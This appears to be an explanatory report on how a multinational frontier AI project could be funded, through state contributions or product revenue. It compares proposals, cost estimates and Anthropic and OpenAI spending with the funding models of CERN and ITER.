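# Paying for a joint frontier AI project: state contributions or product revenue

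## The proposals for a joint project and the two ways to pay for it

A joint frontier AI project is an organisation that several governments would own or oversee together to develop the most capable AI systems. Governments have not yet built one on the scale of the leading companies, but proposals are common. Many are called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European states founded in 1954. CERN's member states fund it, while the leading AI companies get their money from customers and investors. The comparison with CERN therefore leaves open whether governments could fund a joint AI project in the same way or whether the project would have to sell what it builds.

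The comparison with CERN began as an argument about cost. Particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of single research groups, then of universities, then of small countries, until pooling money was the only way to build the next one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees the same pattern in the computing clusters behind large AI models, which academic groups can no longer afford. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly argues in *CERN for AI* that competing in the market for large general-purpose models now takes more investment than any single European government or company can manage. Unlike an accelerator, which is useful to almost no one but physicists, a good AI model has many potential customers, so a joint AI project has a source of income that CERN never had.

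### Developing a model and running it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, Belfield defines frontier models as those trained with the most computation yet. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to build and run AI models, and they measure it in chips, chip-hours or operations. The usual unit for operations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one elementary piece of arithmetic on two numbers. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times that of GPT-2, released two generations earlier.

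A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The final training run is the single large computation that produces the weights of a released model. Before it, researchers try out designs on smaller models, abandon runs that go wrong, and use older models to generate data for the new one. Research compute is the computation used for all of this work, including the final run. A project has to budget for more than the final run, because it needs the earlier work to find out which final run is worth doing.

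Inference means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. It needs the same sort of chips as research, but its cost grows with every request, while research compute costs the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a hundred million. A developer that gave up research would still have to pay for chips to serve its customers.

Suppose a developer spends 10 units a year on research and 4 on inference, and takes in 9 from customers. After paying for inference it has 5 left, which covers half of its research, so it needs outside funding for the other half. If the number of customers doubles at the same price and cost per customer, it takes in 18, spends 8 on inference and has 10 left, enough to cover all of its research. Sales can therefore fund a research programme, but only from what remains after the cost of serving customers, so a project that relies on sales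 needs a large number of customers or very high prices. A laboratory without customers avoids the inference bill but also has no sales income.

### What the proposals would build

The design closest to CERN is a research laboratory. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes one in which governments would contribute directly and the laboratory would supply things that companies have little reason to make, such as benchmarks for a model's robustness or tools for auditing it. The laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems, and its staff would rely on commercial developers for access to them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a very similar body, an "AI Safety Project" with substantial compute of its own, and distinguishes it from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would spread the benefits of advanced AI. The Chatham House laboratory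 is a clear example of a research-only project, meaning a joint project that sells nothing and does not try to match the largest commercial models.

A far more drastic design would give one multinational developer a monopoly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train models above a set amount of compute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but roughly means AI that can do most of the work that people do.) Signatory states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, largely through the cloud companies that rent out compute. They suggested a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so the moratorium would have barred everyone else from training a model with as much compute as GPT-4, which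 was already on sale. MAGIC would put safety before speed, and member states would support it collectively. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses that particle physics lacks and the risk of theft is high. His preferred analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while allies share costs and receive access in tiers. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model as a pilot, and put in more money only if the pilot went well. The US government would probably make most decisions. He expects that companies would take part willingly only if they could profit from the result.

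The fourth design is a commercial organisation under a treaty. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, models the project on Intelsat, the body that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Member states would buy shares in the project and receive part of its profits, and the project would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the AI. Forethought had argued for the analogy a year earlier in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It considered CERN and the Manhattan Project awkward precedents because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, and less for science or war. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes most of the work as closer to a work in progress and says that it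 does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

The label "CERN for AI" is common in the field, although only some of these designs resemble CERN. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found numerous overlapping and competing descriptions of what a CERN for AI would do and sorted them into five concepts. RAND proposes to compare the five using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for judging how attractive an industry is to a firm. Using it means treating a CERN for AI as an organisation with suppliers, customers and rivals, which is not how people usually discuss a physics laboratory.

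Other writers use "CERN for AI" to mean very different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a facility that lends computing power to any large AI research project, a "CERN for AI for Good" for fields such as clean energy and medicine, and a "CERN for AI Safety". The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the phrase for a merger of existing frontier efforts into one highly secure project. The costs would differ enormously, so whether states could afford a "CERN for AI" depends on which one is meant. A shared computing facility can be as large or as small as its members like, whereas a merged frontier project has to be at least as large as the biggest company it replaces.

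### Contributions and sales

Under the contribution route, states pay because they are members. An assessed contribution is money a member owes under a treaty, set by an agreed formula based on a measure such as national income. An in-kind contribution is equipment, staff or computing time given instead of cash. Neither amount depends on whether anyone wants to buy the results.

Under the sales route, users pay for what they use. The project might charge for access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model, or license the model to operators in each country. Private investment also belongs to this route, because investors put in money expecting later sales and will stop if sales disappoint. Revenue dependence means that a developer cannot pay for its next model without selling access to its current ones or raising capital on the promise of doing so.

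Public money can reach the project as either a contribution or product revenue. If a ministry buys access to the project's model for its own staff, that is a sale, even though taxpayers fund it. If a government borrows to pay its share, as Belfield expects governments would, that is a contribution, because the government owes the debt however well the model sells. Shares are harder to classify. Intelsat's members put in capital, paid charges for their use of the satellites and received a return on their investment. A state that buys shares in an AI project on those terms is relying on sales, but one that buys them for influence or security, and would buy more after years without a dividend, is in effect making a contribution. It may not be possible to tell from the treaty text alone which of the two a government is doing, and the difference might only become clear in a year of poor sales.

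Several European plans deliberately combine state contributions with product revenue. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes that shareholders receive dividends from commercial models, with the revenue reinvested in research or used to reduce the cost to taxpayers. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, the think tank estimates that a world-class developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Popa-Fabre, Prud’homme and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models. The summary from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives two precedents for this partnership, CERN, which is funded by state contributions, and Airbus, which sells aircraft. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) also refer to Airbus in the title of *Airbus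 for AI*, their strategy for middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan.

A joint project can also combine state and private contributions without any sales, at least at the start. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory for research whose commercial uses are too distant for many investors. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, private partners have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, and the launch documents do not specify how much of it the laboratory will receive as cash. The seven states are considering an in-kind contribution of 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, which is equivalent to about 11,400 processors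 running day and night. Belfield estimates that a frontier training cluster in 2030 will have tens of millions of such chips, so the initiative is far too small to be a frontier developer. Its founders aim to build models of the physical world and tools for science. They expect spin-off companies, but had not set the terms on which others may use the results.

### Why the source of the money matters

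The choice of funding also affects when a developer releases a model. Belfield lists three pressures on companies to develop and deploy quickly: competition, shareholders and finite cash reserves. A monopoly such as MAGIC would remove the first. The third would remain if the project depended on sales, since it would still have to pay for salaries, electricity and chips while a finished model was being tested, and each month of delay would mean a month without income from that model. This pressure is probably weaker than in a competitive market, because a monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go, its older models keep earning, and it can raise prices or build up a reserve. It would be greatest after an expensive training run, which is also when there is a new and more capable system to test. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to stop building if it cannot show that its models are safe,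 and to wait for new evidence. Forethought wants its project to have room to slow down, and thinks that the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. Either project would need money to cover such a pause. Contributing states can also be impatient, whether for national advantage or for results to show voters, but their payments do not stop because a release is late.

Whether a joint project would have to sell products depends on whether states would pay enough to cover the cost of developing frontier models year after year. This cost excludes serving customers, since the project may not have any. How much states would pay depends as much on political will over decades as on national income. If their contributions fell short, the project could seek the rest from customers, investors or partner companies, or it could scale back its ambitions.

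## What a frontier AI developer spends

Published figures for the cost of frontier AI range from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, mostly because they cover different things. In 2024, Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run at $10–100 million. By November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Training runs have probably become more expensive since 2024, but that explains little of the gap. Belfield's figure covers one training run, while Anthropic's total covers years of computing for every purpose, with some payments running to 2045.

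### Which costs come back every year

The capital cost of a cluster is the price of its chips, the network that joins them, the buildings and the cooling. The amortised cost is the part of that price attributed to one run or one year of use, so a budget that added the two would count the same chips twice. Suppose a cluster costs €24.5 billion and lasts three years, and a final training run uses all of it for 100 days. The run uses about 9% of the cluster's working life, so its amortised cost is €2.2 billion plus electricity. That fits Belfield's rule of thumb that a cluster costs around ten times as much as a frontier run on it.

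The final training run also accounts for a minority of research compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* extends the analysis to MiniMax and Z.ai, two publicly listed Chinese developers, and finds that final runs took the smaller share at both. Both companies publish most of their models, which allowed Epoch AI to estimate what the final runs cost and compare that with all research compute.

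Epoch AI looked at whether companies that are catching up put a larger share of their compute into final runs rather than experiments, because they can copy what the leaders have already found. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not. The sample had only three companies, so a joint project should not budget for this saving.

A joint project without customers would have to pay each year for staff and for research compute, including the final training run. If the project owns its cluster, the cost of research compute consists of electricity, upkeep and a share of the capital cost. If it rents, the rental price covers all three.

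Most of these companies rent at least part of their compute, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. Someone still has to pay for the chips upfront. For the Google-designed chips that Anthropic uses, Epoch AI reports that institutional investors lend the money at the start, Anthropic commits to years of payments, and Broadcom and Google make those payments more dependable. Governments could presumably do the same for a joint project's payments. The project would avoid a huge bill in its first year but would owe money for a long time afterwards.

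### The €31.5 billion estimate, line by line

The most detailed public budget for a joint project is the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 budget for a European "CERN for AI". The Centre wanted the project to match the leading companies' computing infrastructure by 2026, and estimated that this would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each of which combines two AI chips. It published the inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation.

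| Item | Inputs | Centre's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 | €13bn | €13.00bn |
| Interconnect | 28% of the chip price within racks, 15% between racks | €5bn | €5.59bn |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | 470 MW at €14 million per MW | €6.5bn | €6.58bn |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5bn | €4.50bn |
| Energy | 80% use, overhead factor 1.25, €0.07 per kWh | €1.5bn | €0.86bn |
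| Other operations | Lump sum for three years | €1bn | €1.00bn |
| Total over three years | | €31.5bn | €31.53bn |

The €1.5 billion energy line does not follow from its inputs. The chips and their servers can draw 470 MW. At 80% use they draw 376 MW on average, and the overhead factor for cooling and losses brings this back up to 470 MW. Over three years (26,280 hours), the project would consume about 12.4 billion kWh, which costs €0.86 billion at €0.07 per kWh. To reach €1.5 billion, the Centre would have needed a price of about €0.12 per kWh, which may be closer to what a European data centre would pay. The interconnect line is about €0.6 billion too low, so the two errors cancel out and the total is unaffected.

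€31.5 billion over three years averages €10.5 billion a year, but the spending would be uneven. About €24.5 billion is capital, most of it due before the first large run. Staff, energy and operations come to a little over €2 billion a year. The Centre also charges the whole cost of the buildings to the three years, although buildings outlast chips. If the project kept the buildings and replaced the chips and network every three years at the same price, the long-run cost would be closer to €8.3 billion a year. The Centre adds that if the research failed, the project could recover much of the investment by renting the chips to companies and academics, which is true as long as chips stay scarce.

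Salaries make up only about a seventh of the total, even though the average of €500,000 per person is generous for public research. The Centre notes that companies offer top researchers millions of dollars in equity. An organisation without shares would have to match such offers in cash or do without those researchers. Doubling the average cost per person would add €1.5 billion a year, which is still less than the cost of the chips.

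### The same budget at the scale of late 2026

The computing power needed to compete has grown since the Centre set its target. A GB200 superchip does roughly as much training computation as five H100s, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, so the planned cluster equals about 1 million H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was already using the equivalent of about 1.7 million, by Epoch AI's conversion from the company's own figure for electric power, and Anthropic was probably using more than 1 million. These totals include the chips that serve customers. Even so, the cluster that the Centre designed to be competitive in 2026 would have been about as large as Anthropic's entire fleet before the year began.

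The Centre's inputs make it easy to resize the budget. Let *n* be the size of the cluster as a multiple of 200,000 superchips, and *p* the chip price as a multiple of €65,000. Chips and interconnect grow with both, while buildings, energy and operations grow with *n* alone. If staff numbers stay the same, the cost over three years in billions of euros is

18.6 × *n* × *p* + 8.4 × *n* + 4.5

Matching OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 requires *n* = 1.7. The fleet's size in late 2026 is a guess. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its fleet grew in proportion, it would now equal about 5 million H100s, or 1 million superchips. The table shows the yearly cost of each size at three chip prices.

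| Cluster, in GB200 superchips or equivalent | Half the 2024 price | 2024 price | 50% above the 2024 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (the Centre's plan) | €7bn | €11bn | €14bn |
| 340,000 (OpenAI, end of 2025) | €12bn | €17bn | €22bn |
| 1,000,000 (OpenAI, late 2026, extrapolated) | €31bn | €47bn | €62bn |

The middle column's estimate is close to what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. Excluding staff, a cluster of 340,000 superchips costs about €15 billion a year, and Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute that year. The match is less close than these totals suggest, because OpenAI had fewer chips for most of the year than at the end of it.

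It is harder to say which column fits late 2026. Newer chips do more work for each euro, which favours the left-hand column, but buyers are competing for them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors compute under short-term commitments currently costs it "significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. A joint project that had to start quickly would pay that premium too. As an example of current prices at scale, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips under one contract at full delivery. That is $37 billion a year, more than three times the yearly cost of the Centre's whole plan.

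### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

Until October 2026, outsiders learned what OpenAI and Anthropic spent mostly from leaks. Anthropic then published a prospectus for the sale of its shares, which it last updated on 17 November in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US law requires such a document to include audited annual accounts, but the figures for 2026 come from interim statements, which Rijo points out are unaudited.

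Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first six months of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. This implies a nine-month total of $18.8 billion and therefore about $9.8 billion for July to September alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. About half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for the expensive short-term compute.

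Most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half went to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes $2.38 billion to serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion to free use, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The first figure is Anthropic's, but the other two are the outlet's estimates, since Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not disclose the split. Anthropic's engineers write most of their code with Claude, so part of what looks like research compute is inference for the company's staff. A joint project that worked the same way would need this compute even if it had no customers.

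OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs for the year at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That half is roughly $17 billion, which matches the 2025 compute budget implied by Epoch AI's estimate. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI also rented compute from others and may have paid Microsoft for other things. The $50 billion for 2026 is a commitment, and OpenAI's actual spending for that year has not yet been audited.

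Anthropic's prospectus provides a check on leaked spending figures, which seem to have been about right in its case. Before the prospectus, Epoch AI relied on press reports that the company would spend $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and, by inference from its profit margin, $2.7 billion on serving customers, for a total of $6.8 billion. The prospectus implies $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, including about $2 billion in the third quarter. To reach the reported total, Anthropic would have had to spend some $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is quite plausible given how fast it was growing.

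Anthropic has already committed to spend $900.9 billion, and Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. The estimate spreads most of the contracts evenly over their terms and excludes interest. Anthropic could withdraw from some contracts, such as the SpaceXAI deal, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after early 2027. But its main contracts with Broadcom, Google and Amazon end only if one side defaults or breaks the terms.

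### How fast the bill grows

If costs grow by a constant factor *g* each year, the cost after *t* years is C(*t*) = C<sub>0</sub> × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, where C<sub>0</sub> is the cost today. The result depends heavily on *g*. After three years, a $10 billion budget becomes $80 billion if *g* is 2, $270 billion if it is 3, and $640 billion if it is 4.

In September 2024 Belfield expected the cost of a frontier training run to rise from $10–100 million to $10–100 billion within a decade. If that thousandfold increase takes the full ten years, *g* is about 2. Spending has since grown much faster. In late 2026 Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending was growing by a factor of 4 per year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Anthropic's compute bill was just $433 million in 2023.

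The two sets of numbers measure different things, because Belfield was forecasting single runs and You counts all compute, including inference. Paying customers do not account for the difference at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that the cost of serving them rose 2.3-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold. A joint project that served no customers but tried to keep up with the research would therefore have avoided the slower-growing part of the spending.

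Belfield also published a table of costs by model generation, in 2023 dollars. GPT-5 had not been released when he wrote it, so the figures from GPT-5 onward were forecasts.

| Generation | Final training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million |
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
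| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion |

The Centre's figures from the same year support the GPT-5 row. It thought a single campus of 40,000 superchips could train models to match those the leading companies were then developing. At its prices, such a campus costs about €5 billion, in the middle of Belfield's range for a cluster. But OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, the year it released GPT-5, would have cost about €43 billion at those prices. Belfield's range may be right for the cluster needed for one training run and still be a poor guide for governments to a developer's budget, because a developer needs several times as many chips for everything else.

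The forecasts for runs are harder to check, because developers who keep their models' weights private do not usually publish how many weights a model has or how much data they trained it on. Without these numbers, outside estimates of training compute are largely guesswork, and there is no firm public figure for the closed frontier models of 2026 to compare with the table. Anthropic's prospectus is vague on the point. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes it as warning that training runs may take weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars", and that any of them may fail. If OpenAI put a tenth of its $50 billion for 2026 into one run, that run would cost $5 billion, which fits the GPT-6 row. However, the forecast ranges span a factor of ten, so a forecast can be far off and still look correct.

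Growth at the present rate cannot last long. If Anthropic's bill of nearly $40 billion a year kept quadrupling every year, it would reach about $2.5 trillion a year by late 2029, far more than the total the company has agreed to pay through 2045. The contracts do point to rapid growth over the next year. The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is more than three times what Anthropic spent on compute in the preceding twelve months, and new contracts will add to it.

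### Three yearly figures for a joint project

Governments considering a project without customers could plan to spend between about $12 billion and $80 billion a year, depending on how close to the frontier they want to be and when.

The low figure is the Centre's budget of €10.5 billion a year, or about $12 billion at $1.15 to the euro. It pays for 200,000 superchips and 3,000 staff. In late 2026 this would be a very large research laboratory, with more computing power than any university, but it would probably not keep up with the leading companies.

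A middle figure of $30 billion a year would pay for a research effort like Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026. That includes $26 billion for research, which is two thirds of Anthropic's $39 billion in compute, and about $3 billion for its roughly 5,300 employees at the Centre's rate per person. The two-thirds share is the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from the first half of the year. If Anthropic rented its short-term compute mainly to serve customers, and research stayed at its first-half pace of $12 billion a year, the figure would be only $15 billion. A project with long-term contracts would also avoid some of the premium that Anthropic paid for short-term compute.

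The high figure, $80 billion, is a projection for late 2027. It is the $26 billion of research compute multiplied by 3, the slower of You's two growth rates, plus the same staff costs. This may be too high, since it exceeds the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has contracted to pay for all purposes in the year to September 2027. But advance contracts covered only about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, and a project is unlikely to have a working cluster before late 2027, even if the treaty were signed today. A project that had to keep up with the frontier after that would need a bigger budget every year, while one that settled for a fixed level of capability could expect its costs to fall.

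## How CERN, ITER and the International Space Station are paid for

Governments jointly fund the particle physics laboratory CERN, the experimental fusion reactor ITER, and the International Space Station. None of these very large technical projects earns much from customers, so they show what contributions alone can provide for a joint project. CERN's members pay cash into a single budget, ITER's members mostly build parts of the machine and ship them to France, and the Space Station's partners pay for their own hardware and settle many shared costs by barter.

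### CERN's contributions

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), requires every member to pay towards construction and running costs. Members contribute roughly in proportion to their net national income (what residents earn in a year, minus the wear on buildings and machines), averaged over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The CERN Council, on which every member state sits, can lower a poorer country's share and cap what any one member pays towards a programme.

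Contributions to CERN for 2026 come to CHF 1,232 million, or about $1.5 billion at $1.25 to the Swiss franc. On CERN's scale for the year, Germany owes CHF 252 million (20.4%), the United Kingdom 186 million (15.1%), France 160 million, Italy 119 million and Estonia 2 million. Ten associate members, including India and Brazil, add CHF 44 million. Because the shares are relative, a country can owe less when other economies grow faster or when new members join. Germany owes CHF 6 million less than the 258 million on CERN's scale for 2024, although the total has risen by almost 1%.

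The CERN Council sets the total to be shared among member states. Each state has one vote regardless of its contribution, and a budget needs the support of two thirds of the members represented and voting. If all 25 vote, 17 votes are enough, so the 17 smallest contributors, which provide 23% of the money, legally could impose a budget on the eight largest, which provide 77%. Large contributors have more say on the Finance Committee. When it considered CERN's annual report for 2025, a favourable recommendation needed the support of members paying at least 51% of contributions, so the four largest contributors together could have blocked it.

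Members can also leave by giving written notice. Membership ends at the close of the following financial year, so a departing member has to pay for one to two more years. The Council can keep members in for longer by setting a minimum period of participation in a particular programme, along with a limit on what the programme may spend in that period. This stops a government from voting for a new accelerator and then leaving before the main bills arrive.

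CERN's treaty only partly explains its stable, long-term funding. Hoos and Irgens, who chair a European confederation of AI laboratories that has campaigned for a CERN for AI, credit the treaty, which obliges members to pay their shares. But it does not fix the total, and a two-thirds majority could halve next year's budget without breaking any rule. The funding seems to stay steady because members have already paid for the machines, which produce results for decades.

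When a member cannot pay, the others make up the difference. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the CERN Council has repeatedly waived the contribution of Ukraine, an associate member. For 2022, the full members covered the missing CHF 500,000 in proportion to their shares, according to a Council resolution. A gap that small is easy to cover. If Germany stopped paying, the other 24 full members would each have to pay about 26% more, or CERN would have to shrink.

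New CERN members pay an entry fee towards the machines existing members have already bought, which reduces what the existing members owe. Slovenia, which became a full member in June 2025, owed CHF 4.1 million, or 1.25 times its full annual contribution. On those terms, a state could save a lot of money by letting others build first and joining later, although it would have no vote until it joined.

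Total contributions to CERN grow very slowly. For 2026, the CERN Council expected staff to cost 1.24% more and materials 0.26% less, which gave an overall index of 0.39%, and it raised contributions by that amount (CERN Council, *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council*, 2025). Indexing of this kind protects CERN against rising prices but does not increase its budget in real terms.

CERN spent CHF 1,398 million ($1.7 billion) in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Of this, CHF 327 million went to projects such as accelerator upgrades and studies of future colliders, and the rest went to running the laboratory. "Sales and miscellaneous" brought in CHF 41 million, less than 3% of revenue. Nearly half of that came from costs CERN passed on to outside accounts, and the remainder included income from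 scrap metal, the gift shop and insurance claims. CERN could hardly sell its results, because its treaty requires it to publish them or make them generally available.

### How CERN built a collider without a bigger budget

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring in which CERN accelerates and collides protons. In 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, which helps explain why matter has mass. The European Investment Bank's *Breakthrough discovery backed by EIB loan* (2012) quotes Rolf Heuer, then CERN's Director-General, as calling it "challenging" to build such a machine "with a flat budget".

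A flat budget can pay for a large machine if the laboratory takes long enough. Suppose a laboratory receives 10 units a year and needs 7 to run what it already has. Over ten years, the remaining 3 a year pay for a machine that costs 30. Construction spending varies from year to year, though. If the builders need 6 a year in two of the middle years, the laboratory can borrow the missing 6 and repay it over the next two years, once spending on the machine has dropped. The loan lets the laboratory buy the magnets when it needs them, but it adds no money to the total budget, and any interest is an extra cost.

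In December 2002, CERN borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank, the European Union's public lender, for the last phase of construction of the Large Hadron Collider. CERN (2002) noted that its Council had foreseen a loan when it approved the collider in 1996. The bank put the cost of the whole project at about €2.5 billion, so the loan covered about an eighth.

Swissinfo's *Cost of super accelerator explodes* reports that by then the collider's expected cost had risen by a third, from CHF 2.6 billion to about 3.45 billion. CERN's spokesman expected it to cover the increase through a mixture of borrowing, cutting other research and asking its members for more money. Any additional spending needs a new estimate and the Council's approval, so the Director-General cannot simply bill the members. CERN had planned to finish the collider in 2006 but started it in 2008.

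Countries outside CERN also helped. The United States contributed $531 million to the collider and its detectors, much of it as equipment, and Japan, Russia, India and Canada supplied parts. CERN is paying for the current upgrade of the collider in a similar way. Early Warning System's *CERN*, an entry in a database of development bank projects, lists a second European loan of $258 million, about a quarter of the project's listed cost. American laboratories have assembled and tested all 16 magnets they promised for installation in the coming shutdown. But Japanese magnets are late, and delays to American radio-frequency cavities are holding up assembly in Canada. CERN can do little except wait, because it is not the customer in those contracts.

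CERN's next machine would be much harder to pay for out of a flat budget. The Future Circular Collider would occupy a new tunnel about 90 kilometres long and cost about CHF 15 billion, equal to twelve years of all members' contributions. At the rate CERN spent on all its projects in 2025, paying for it would take 46 years. *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, from the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef, reports that in May 2026 the Council told CERN's management to prepare a decision and seek political support and funding. The Council hopes to decide by 2028. CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026) records that the Council has since approved the next design phase, and that its members will meet in Estonia in February 2027 to work out how to govern the project.

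Some of the money for a CHF 15 billion collider at CERN would have to come from outside the normal contributions. By December 2025 private donors had made pledges, which the CERN Council discussed behind closed doors. Hoos and Irgens argue that purely public funding has helped CERN succeed by keeping private interests out of decisions. The CHF 14 million in donations CERN received in 2025 was a small departure from that model, and using donations to pay for a noticeable part of the collider would be a much larger one.

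### ITER and payment in components

ITER is an experimental reactor being built in southern France to show that nuclear fusion can work as a source of energy. Seven parties signed its treaty in Paris in November 2006: Euratom (the European Union's nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The treaty appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

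Euratom pays 45.5% of ITER's construction cost, and the other six members pay 9.1% each. Once the reactor is running, Euratom's share will fall to 34%, and France, as the host country, will pay a fifth of that. The United States and Japan will then pay 13% each, and the remaining four members 10% each. These shares don't appear to depend on national income. During construction, India owes as much as the United States, whose economy is many times larger.

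ITER's members owe the project mostly equipment. The treaty lists components, materials, services and seconded staff as contributions in kind, alongside cash for the central organisation in France. Each member has a "Domestic Agency", which normally handles its contributions and orders the components from manufacturers. Governments like this arrangement because much of the money goes to their own firms, which also learn to make things that few others can.

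In-kind payment makes ITER's total cost very hard to determine. The European Commission's report on the negotiations shows that the parties agreed the value of the contributions in technical documents separate from the treaty. A member that delivers a component gets credit for the agreed value, whatever it actually spent. Suppose two members each owe a component valued at 100, and one builds it for 90 and the other for 160. Both have paid in full, and the shared accounts show 200, although taxpayers have spent 250. Finding the real total would mean adding up the spending of seven agencies with different currencies, wages and accounting rules.

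Estimating ITER's total cost from one country's spending is also risky. If a member with a one-eleventh share spends $4 billion, the whole reactor costs $44 billion only if the other members' factories are equally expensive. In 2018 the ITER Organization put the cost of construction at about $22 billion, while the US Department of Energy put it at $65 billion. The gap is due more to the method of payment than to incompetence by either estimator.

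If an ITER component is more expensive than expected, the member that promised it must pay the difference. If the central organisation needs more money, the members must agree unanimously on a new total budget. Changing how they split it also requires unanimity. A country that pays one-eleventh can therefore block an increase that all the other members want. Members can use a vote weighted by contributions only for annual budgets within the agreed total. CERN's two-thirds rule makes it much easier to outvote a reluctant member.

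The components also have to fit together, so one late delivery can delay work that other members have paid for, while the central staff still need salaries. In 2024 the ITER Organization proposed a new schedule, with research starting in 2034. Under the old plan, the reactor was to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2025. The proposal also moved the date for running it on deuterium and tritium, the fuel that would produce substantial fusion power, from 2035 to 2039. The organisation estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion.

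The new dates do not fit the treaty very well. It came into force in October 2007 and runs for 35 years, until 2042, with up to the last five years set aside for shutting the reactor down. On the 2024 schedule, ITER would begin its most important experiments during those five years. The members can extend the treaty by up to ten years in total, but they must agree unanimously at least six years before it expires. That means deciding by 2036, before the reactor has run on its proper fuel. The extension may not change the framework of their financial contributions.

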